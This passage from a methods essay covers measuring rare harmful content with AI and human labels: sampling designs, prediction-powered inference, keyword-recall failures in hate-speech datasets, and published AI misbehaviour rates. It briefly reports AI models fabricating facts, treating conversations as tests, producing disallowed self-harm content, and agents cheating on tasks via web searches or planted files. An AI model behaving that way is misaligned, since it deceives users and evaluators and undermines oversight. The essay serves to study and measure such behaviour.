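Wu and Resnick argue that the choice of assumption depends on how the labels arise. If a person's opinion determines the words of their review, the words typical of each opinion may stay the same while the mix of opinions shifts, which favours assuming stable score distributions. If readers judge whether a review is helpful, a stable curve is more plausible, although it needs further assumptions. They also warn against reading the score distributions directly from an oversampled set. In the equal split, 99.5% of the positives carry the signal, compared with 80% in the population.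 To recover the population's distributions, the evaluator has to estimate the curve first and then combine it with the population's scores.

Pinterest uses a stable curve to measure content exposure in A/B experiments, which show different versions of the site to different groups of users. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, divide a classifier's scores into buckets and estimate the share of positives in each from the daily sample labelled by a language model. For each experimental group, they then need only the share of views in each bucket:

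prevalence = Σ c_b P_b,

where c_b is the group's share of views in bucket b and P_b is the share of positives there. The variance is Σ c_b² Var(P_b). The system covers about 100 experiments a day without additional labels.

In an experiment that removed items with high scores, estimated prevalence fell from 3.61% to 2.91% when a language model labelled each group separately. The bucket estimate fell from 3.81% to 2.78%, an effect nearly 50% larger. For a second category, the bucket method's effect was nearly 60% larger. The calibration curve may not have been stable, because the experiment filtered on the same score that the bucket method relies on. For a change to a menu icon, both methods correctly showed no significant effect.

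Across about 300 checks, the bucket method's 95% interval contained the language model's separate estimate 92% of the time. That is a good result, given that the separate estimate also has sampling error. But the calibration also used the language model's labels, so any consistent error in them affects both figures and the checks can't detect it. The experiments Xu and colleagues describe in detail involve categories that make up 1% to 4% of views, where false positives matter far less than at 0.1%.

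### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids assuming that anything stays stable. It takes the average machine label over the whole population and corrects it with the average difference between human and machine labels on a random sample. If g_i is the machine's label for item i and y_i the human one, the estimate is

(average g over all N items) + (average of y − g over the n human-labelled items).

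The result is unbiased even if the machine's labels are inaccurate, because the second term estimates their average error. The method assumes that people label correctly, that the sampling probabilities are known, and that the same human labels were not used to train the machine.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the invented population, the language model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate makes 1,099 mistakes, but there are only 1,000 positives. The mistakes are therefore slightly harder to estimate from a random sample than the positives themselves. With 2,000 human labels, the standard error is 0.074 percentage points, compared with 0.071 from the human labels alone.

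A version called PPI++ multiplies the machine labels by a factor λ in both terms. The best λ is the covariance of human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels. Here it is 0.47, which lowers the standard error to 0.054.

The stratified form applies the correction within each stratum and adds up the results according to stratum size:

Σ W_h × [average g in stratum h + average of y − g in its human-labelled sample].

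Each stratum can then have its own sampling rate and its own λ. If the machine's verdicts define the strata, g is the same for every item in a stratum, so it cancels out and leaves the ordinary stratified estimator. The split above into 200 and 1,800 human labels is therefore already a stratified prediction-powered design.

| How 2,000 human labels are used | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
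| Random sample, no machine labels | 0.071 |
| Prediction-powered, random sample | 0.074 |
| Same, with the best λ | 0.054 |
| Neyman allocation by warning sign, no machine labels | 0.040 |
| Stratified by the machine's verdict | 0.024 |

For rare harm, choosing which items people label improves precision more than adding machine predictions to a random sample. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, combines targeted sampling with machine predictions. It predicts every label, then uses human labels to correct the predictions. The correction applies the Horvitz-Thompson estimator to the machine's errors, dividing each error by the item's inclusion probability. A comment is more likely to be sampled if it has more weight in the final result or if its label is more uncertain. For plain prevalence, where every item has the same weight, the sampling probability is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the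 standard deviation in Neyman's formula.

After a pilot, Threadsafe draws at least 10% of each batch uniformly, so every comment can still be sampled even if the model is confidently wrong about it. In simulations, its intervals for trends contained the correct result as often as stated with as few as 250 human labels. In the worst case, the intervals from PPI++, which samples uniformly, contained the correct result in only 55% of simulations. Some of those trends depended heavily on a few comments that a small uniform sample usually missed, as also happens with low-signal positives.

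### What AI developers have published

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation on ChatGPT.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The second row uses a broader definition for messages, which includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially as its methods develop. It gives no sample size, sampling method, confidence intervals or error rates. In a footnote, it says useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

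If OpenAI simply counted flagged messages, the false positive rate can't have been above 0.01%, or false positives alone would have produced a higher psychosis figure. But even at a rate of 0.005%, half of the counted messages would be false positives.

OpenAI also reports that a model update reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. A constant false positive rate would make that reduction look smaller than it was. But if the new model's style changed how often the grader makes mistakes, the reported reduction could be too large or too small. OpenAI states that error rates on its deliberately difficult test conversations, where the new model scored 92% and the old one 27%, don't represent average traffic.

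Sharma and colleagues disclosed more about the January 2026 figures for Claude. They drew conversations at random from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with negligible relevance, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem of any kind. If it kept 90% of those with severe reality distortion potential, correcting for this loss alone would raise the published rate from 0.076% to 0.084%. Screening also limits false positives, because the larger model can't wrongly flag conversations that have been removed.

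Sharma and colleagues also estimated that 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample was large, but it covers only sampling error. One false positive per 10,000 conversations would raise the estimate by 0.01 percentage points, almost three times the interval's half-width. Their finding that potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time comes from conversations that users chose to submit as feedback, so the selection probabilities are unknown. They acknowledge that a change in who submits feedback could explain the increase.

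In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published rates of misbehaviour by ChatGPT's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled uniformly from eligible traffic and analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. For GPT-5.4, rates per 100,000 replies ranged from 322 for fabricated facts to 2.2 for signs that the model was treating the conversation as a test. The rate for disallowed self-harm content was 3.7.

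The measurement sample for GPT-5.4 contained about 700,000 items, so the self-harm rate corresponds to roughly 26 cases, which gives an interval of about ±38%. An AI model assigned all the labels. Williams and colleagues write that these measurements "have been validated but may be imperfect" and refer to earlier validation work, but don't give false positive rates by category.

The study's main purpose was to forecast these rates before release by having a new model continue old conversations. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later measurements, though one was 21 times too low. Because the same AI graders produced both figures, a close match supports the forecasting method but not the accuracy of the labels. Rates also varied from week to week during a single model's release, and in the median category this variation was larger than the change between successive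 models. Updates to the system's instructions may have caused some of it, but a published rate still depends on when the developer measured it.

A companion article by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could make similar estimates from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had OpenAI's models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the misbehaviour rates in these replies with the rates in real traffic, which they estimated from at least around 200,000 conversations per model. For 95% of the predictions, the two rates were within a factor of about 11 of each other.

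The article describes the method as reaching rates as low as 0.001%, or one in 100,000 replies. A behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at all, according to the article's calculations. These figures account only for sampling, and the article doesn't report the AI judge's error rates. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 100,000 would on average produce a measured rate of 0.001% for a behaviour that never occurs.

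| | Sampling | Information about label error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not described | Accepts some false positives; no rates |
| Sharma and colleagues | Random, 1.5 million conversations | Screening keeps almost 90%; over 95% of ratings within one level of human ratings |
| Williams and colleagues | Uniform, 1.3 million conversations, exclusions listed | Graders validated earlier; no rates by category |
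| Sheahan and Carroll | At least about 200,000 conversations per model | No rates |

The three studies that describe their samples used AI to label very large numbers of conversations, so sampling error is small for all but the rarest behaviours. None of the four publications gives a false positive rate for its prevalence labels, which is the figure readers would most need to correct the estimates. Human review of a random sample of flagged conversations in each category would show what share were flagged correctly.

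Oversampling becomes necessary again for still rarer failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest using stratified sampling to make such failures more common in the sample, then correcting for the bias. When failures are that rare, even a grader that wrongly flags one conversation in a million would produce ten false positives for every real failure, so people would have to check every flagged conversation before applying the weights.

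## Harmful behaviour that the signal does not flag

In the invented population, the signal does not flag 200 of the 1,000 positives. An evaluator who labels only flagged items learns nothing about these 200, and weighting can't correct for this because unflagged items have no chance of selection. If most, but not all, of the labelled items are flagged, the evaluator usually learns very little about the unflagged ones.

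### What a sample without positives rules out

Suppose the evaluator labels 1,000 low-signal items and finds no positives, which happens in 82% of equal splits. At 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Among 980,000 items, that would be 2,940 hidden positives, almost 15 times the true number.

The signal's own recall, meaning the share of all positives that carry it, is therefore almost unknown. With 200 hidden positives it is 800/1,000, or 80%. With 2,940 it is 800/3,740, or 21%. In general, if n low-signal labels include no positives, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, and the signal's recall is at least

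H / (H + 3N/n),

where H is the number of high-signal positives, treated here as known, and N is the size of the low-signal stratum.

| Low-signal labels, all negative | Most hidden positives | Lowest recall of the signal | Chance of finding no positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14,700 | 5% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 2,940 | 21% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 588 | 58% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 73% | 13% |

The last column uses the true number of hidden positives, 200. A large enough sample will probably contain some of them, and the evaluator can then estimate their number rather than only put an upper bound on it. Finding five takes about 24,500 labels on average, or ten working weeks at a minute per label. Five positives would imply between 65 and 467 hidden ones, so the signal's recall could be anywhere from 63% to 92%.

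The same uncertainty affects every detector tested on the set. Detector A from the earlier examples catches 720 of the 800 high-signal positives. If there were 2,940 other positives, its overall recall would be 19% if it missed them all and 98% if it caught them all.

### What keyword lists have missed

Research on abusive language offers the best evidence of how much a narrow signal can miss, because researchers there have relied on keywords for years. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 73 that selected posts by keyword search, 26 that targeted particular pages or platforms, and 25 that targeted particular users. Some datasets belong to more than one group.

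*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six datasets. Three consisted of a random sample plus added abusive posts, for example from users whom moderators had blocked. The other three came from searches for topics that attract abuse. Abuse without abusive words was more common in the topic-search datasets, where 33% to 51% of abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms, compared with 65% to 77% in the first three.

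But this subtler abuse covered only a few topics. One widely used dataset of 16,165 tweets contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators, so "football" and "commentator" became strong predictors of abuse. When Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on it and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, it labelled 70% of them abusive, though at most 5% were. Removing the 17 search terms from the dataset lowered the classifier's F1 from 80.5 to 76.3, and removing 25 topic words instead lowered it to 74.7. The same kind of classifier, trained on this dataset, had an F1 of only 53 to 62 on the other five datasets.

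One account had written 99% of the dataset's racist tweets, so a detector that recognised this person's habits could score well without recognising racism from anyone else.

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that the six datasets came from different websites, which could explain the differences in difficulty. They used both boosted random sampling and topic sampling to draw samples of 20,000 posts from the same source. On Wikipedia discussions, F1 for abusive posts was 66 with the boosted random sample and 52 with the topic sample. On comments from news sites, it was 34 and 29. Changing the source mattered more than changing the sampling method, which is a good reason not to attribute every difference between datasets to sampling. However, these results don't show how much abuse a topic search misses, because each classifier was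 trained and tested on the same kind of sample, so abuse outside the chosen topics didn't affect the topic-sample scores.

The choice of search terms also affects what a dataset contains. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that a dataset gathered with terms that were not themselves offensive contained far fewer slurs than two others gathered by different methods.

Directly measuring how much harm the signal misses requires labelling a random sample and counting the harmful items that the signal does not flag. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) did this for Nigerian Twitter in *NaijaHate*. They first used 89 keywords associated with hate and 45 that named frequently targeted communities to select 1,607 tweets. About a third of these were hateful, and only 7.5% of the hateful ones contained none of the keywords. They also labelled 30,000 random tweets, of which 49 were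 hateful, and 94% of those contained none of the keywords.

The keyword list therefore caught about three of the 49 hateful tweets, a recall of 6% (95% interval roughly 2% to 17%). Even the upper end is below the 21% worst case calculated above. An evaluator with only the keyword sample could not have discovered that recall was this low.

Tonneau and colleagues instead emphasise average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds), which for their best model was 83% on held-out tweets from the selected data and 34% on the random sample. Much of that drop would happen even if the keywords had missed nothing, because precision falls when positives are rarer. Recall is more informative here. The highest-scoring 1% of random tweets contained 60% of the hateful ones, and the highest-scoring 10% contained 76%. About 12 of the 49 hateful tweets were therefore outside the top tenth, where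 reviewers working through a queue would rarely see them.

In a larger study, *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 20,000 random tweets from a single day for each of eight languages and four countries. The hateful tweets that the best model ranked outside its top 1% were disproportionately political in ten of the 12 samples. Political hate was also much more common in two thirds of the samples than in the academic datasets for the same language or country. Models did better where the targets of hate in those datasets resembled those in the samples (a correlation of 0.76), but having more labelled data didn't help significantly. The correlation is based on only 12 samples. Annotators had also disagreed more often about the missed tweets, so some of the apparent misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as hate.

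Current models would probably score higher than the older detectors in these studies. Wiegand and colleagues used a simple text classifier from the 2010s, and the general-purpose language models in *HateDay* had only eight billion parameters. But better detectors wouldn't change the share of hateful tweets without a keyword, which depends on the tweets and the keyword list. *Implicitly abusive language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) responds to the problem by listing subtypes of abuse that contain no abusive words, and argues that researchers should study them separately.

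### Unverified patients and unjudged documents

Medical researchers call a version of this problem *partial verification*. Doctors seldom order an invasive procedure for someone whose first test was negative, so they learn the true diagnosis mainly for people who tested positive.

The signal can be treated as the first test. Suppose reviewers verify all 20,000 high-signal items and a random 2% of the other 980,000, or 19,600 items. They find 800 positives in the first group and about four in the second. Computed from the verified items alone, the signal's recall is 800/804, or 99.5%, and its false positive rate is 49%. The true figures are 80% and 1.9%. The standard correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, scales each group up to its full size, as sampling weights do. The four positives in the 2% sample then count as 200, so recall is 800/1,000, or 80%.

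The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those with the disease are as likely to be verified as those without it. Doctors violate this assumption whenever they investigate a patient who tested negative but looks ill. If users' complaints had determined which 19,600 low-signal items to verify, those items might include 40 of the 200 hidden positives. Scaling up would then give an estimate of 2,000 hidden positives and a recall of 29%. Complaints can help find harm, but they can't replace a random sample.

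In tests of search engines, missing labels can also penalise a better system. Nobody can judge every document for every query, so evaluators pool the top results from several systems, have people judge the pool, and usually count everything outside it as irrelevant. A new system that finds relevant documents outside the pool then gets no credit for them. The US standards institute NIST has used pools in its TREC evaluations for nearly 30 years, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021).

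The same thing happens in a harm evaluation if the evaluator labels every high-signal item and assumes that the rest are harmless. Here are two invented detectors that each flag 1,000 items:

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| High-signal positives flagged | 720 | 700 |
| Low-signal positives flagged | 0 | 150 |
| Harmless items flagged | 280 | 150 |
| Measured precision | 72% | 70% |
| True precision | 72% | 85% |
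| Measured recall | 90% | 88% |
| True recall | 72% | 85% |

Detector D is better on both metrics but appears worse on both, because the 150 extra cases it finds count as false alarms. Leaving unlabelled items out of the calculation would remove the penalty, but D would still get no credit for finding them. Having people label a random sample of 100 of D's flags from the low-signal stratum would reveal most of the error with little effort.

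### Estimating recall under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, but a platform can't calculate recall without knowing how many violations its system missed. Wei and colleagues described how to estimate that number and tested the method in a simulation and on Reddit.

One study simulated moderation with a filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords. The data were 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic according to human labels. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which 32,000 were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%.

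To estimate recall without labelling everything, the evaluator first works out how many removals were correct. The evaluator then labels a sample of the comments that remain, multiplies the share of violations by the number of remaining comments to get the number missed, and computes

recall = correct removals / (correct removals + missed violations).

Here 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic. Estimating this share to within 20% narrows recall to between 29% and 38%, and Wei and colleagues calculated how many labels that would take. For the stratified versions, a classifier scored the remaining comments and split them into eight strata of equal size. The evaluator labelled 50 comments from each stratum, then used the results to divide the rest of the labels among the strata in roughly Neyman proportions.

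| How the strata were made | Labels needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No strata, random sample | 2,247 | – |
| Simple classifier based on single words | 1,242 | 45% |
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 961 | 57% |
| RoBERTa, a larger one | 940 | 58% |
| RoBERTa, ideal strata and allocation | 353 | 84% |

The result in the last row depends on knowing the true labels in advance, so it only shows how much room for improvement remains. Even the simple classifier saved almost half the work.

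For the Reddit study, Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks in six communities in December 2022. Their classifier had been trained on a seventh, which made the test more realistic.

| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Labels needed, random | Labels needed, stratified | Recall, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 13% |
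| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 84% |

Stratification reduced the number of labels needed by between 15% and 42%, which is less than in the simulation but still useful. The annotator labelled about 600 comments an hour, so even the largest number of labels in the table would take less than two days' work. The saving would matter more if the harm were rarer.

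The recall figures are upper limits because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly removed attack. This especially inflates the figure for r/legaladvice, whose moderators removed 7.65% of comments, many for being off topic. If only a tenth of the removals were personal attacks, recall would be 34% instead of 84%. The figures also include removals by human moderators, while the legal requirement covers only automated systems.

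The published confidence intervals appear to be too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the paper gives 1.25% to 1.75% for the share of attacks, a relative error of about 17% either way. But the estimate comes from 400 labels, six of them attacks, and according to the table, getting within 20% takes 5,027 labels. An ordinary interval for six in 400 runs from about 0.7% to 3.2%, and stratification would narrow it only somewhat. The upper limit on recall could then be anywhere from 70% to 92%. The contrast with r/politics remains, since the same calculation there gives 7% to 14%.

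The European Commission has since standardised the reports through its *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. Platforms had to start collecting data in a common format on 1 July 2025, and the first reports in that format were due at the beginning of 2026. Wei and colleagues point out that an earlier draft of the templates included an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". A platform using the keyword filter in their simulation could have reported 95% and 5%, and readers would not have known that the filter missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

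### Finding unflagged harm

The most dependable remedy is a *random floor*, the randomly drawn share of the sample in defensive importance sampling. It is also the most expensive. For *NaijaHate*, three people labelled each of the 30,000 random tweets and found one hateful tweet per 612. The Kenyan sample in *HateDay* contained 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000.

A small floor provides little information about harmful behaviour that the signal misses. With a 10% floor and 2,000 labels, the evaluator could find no positives among the roughly 196 low-signal items even if the signal had missed around 15,000. The labels become more useful when the evaluator combines them over time. Labelling 1,000 low-signal items a week would produce about five positives in half a year, provided that the harm and the signal's relation to it don't change much over that time.

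For the same number of labels, adding signals that work differently from the first finds more of the harm that the first one misses. Tonneau and colleagues trained a classifier on their Nigerian keyword sample. They then ran it on 100 million tweets, labelled 100 tweets from the highest-scoring tenth, and retrained it, repeating these steps 25 times. About a quarter of the tweets it selected were hateful, and 72.5% of the hateful ones contained none of the original keywords.

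Rahman and colleagues instead built a pool of tweets by training five types of classifier on five existing datasets and selecting every tweet that any of the resulting models scored above a threshold. People then labelled a random sample of 4,999 tweets from the pool. About 14% were hateful, and roughly one in eight of the hateful tweets contained no word from a standard list of hate words, so a purely keyword-based dataset would have none of them. These tweets were also harder to detect. A model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, found four of the 15 in the test set, compared with 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that did contain a listed word. With only 15 tweets, recall on this group could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%.

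That one-in-eight share isn't directly comparable with the 94% in Nigeria, because Rahman and colleagues used a much broader list, which matched about two thirds of the tweets in their test set. They also didn't label a sample of the tweets that every model scored below the threshold, so nobody knows how much hate the pool missed.

Evaluators can estimate how many positives the original signal misses from its overlap with a second signal, but the estimate will be too low if both tend to flag the same blatant cases, as they often do. Ecologists use the same method to estimate a fish population, marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose there are 1,000 positives, and reviewers label everything that either signal flags. The original signal finds 800 positives and the second finds 500. If the signals are independent, about 400 positives carry both flags,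 and the estimated total is 800 × 500/400, or 1,000, which is correct. If 480 carry both flags instead, the formula gives 833, which implies that the original signal missed only 33 positives when it actually missed 200.

A language model can now read every item, so it can serve as the second signal. With the 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate assumed earlier, it would flag 180 low-signal positives and about 980 harmless items, so people could find the 180 by checking about 1,160 items instead of about 880,000 random ones. If the unflagged harm is harder to recognise and the model catches only half of it, they would still find 100 positives among about 1,080 flagged items. Estimating how many positives the model missed would still require labelling a random sample of the items that neither signal flagged.

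Evaluators who search the records of AI agents face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, describes a search for agents that refused to carry out cybersecurity tests. The first scanner looked for the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals, but manual review found clear refusals that contained none of these terms, and the wording varied between generations of models. The researchers replaced the scanner with a language model that reads the whole transcript and distinguishes explicit refusals from quiet avoidance of the task.

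One way to find harmful behaviour that the signal misses is to run different kinds of scanner in parallel and review the cases where they disagree. Another is to sample transcripts that no scanner flagged. For a very rare behaviour, it can help to start with a broader scanner. For example, a search for agents that cheat through web searches could start with a scanner for any internet use. This works only if the broad category includes nearly all of the target behaviour. Finding agents that cheat by reading a file left on the computer would require a different search.

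Checking unflagged transcripts takes less work here because there are fewer transcripts and the behaviours are often more common. Suppose a scanner correctly flags 40 of 1,240 transcripts. If people read 100 of the other 1,200 and find no further cases, at most about 36 remain, so the scanner's recall is at least 53%. Reading 300 without finding any would raise that minimum to 77%.

Lawyers reviewing documents for a lawsuit do a similar check. After software or a keyword search picks out the documents that seem relevant, they draw a random sample from the rest and measure the share that is relevant, known as the *elusion rate*. Rahman and colleagues note that legal searches usually start with a very broad filter, whereas lists of hate words are narrow so that more of the selected posts will be hateful. A broad filter misses fewer relevant documents but gives reviewers more irrelevant ones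 to read.

A low elusion rate can be misleading if readers don't know how many documents were discarded. Suppose a search discards 90,000 documents and 1% of them are relevant, so it misses 900. If it found 9,000 relevant documents, its recall is 91%, but if it found only 900, its recall is 50%. In the invented population, the warning sign's elusion rate is only 0.02%, but it misses a fifth of the harm. An audit should report the estimated number of missed cases, with its upper limit, next to the number found.
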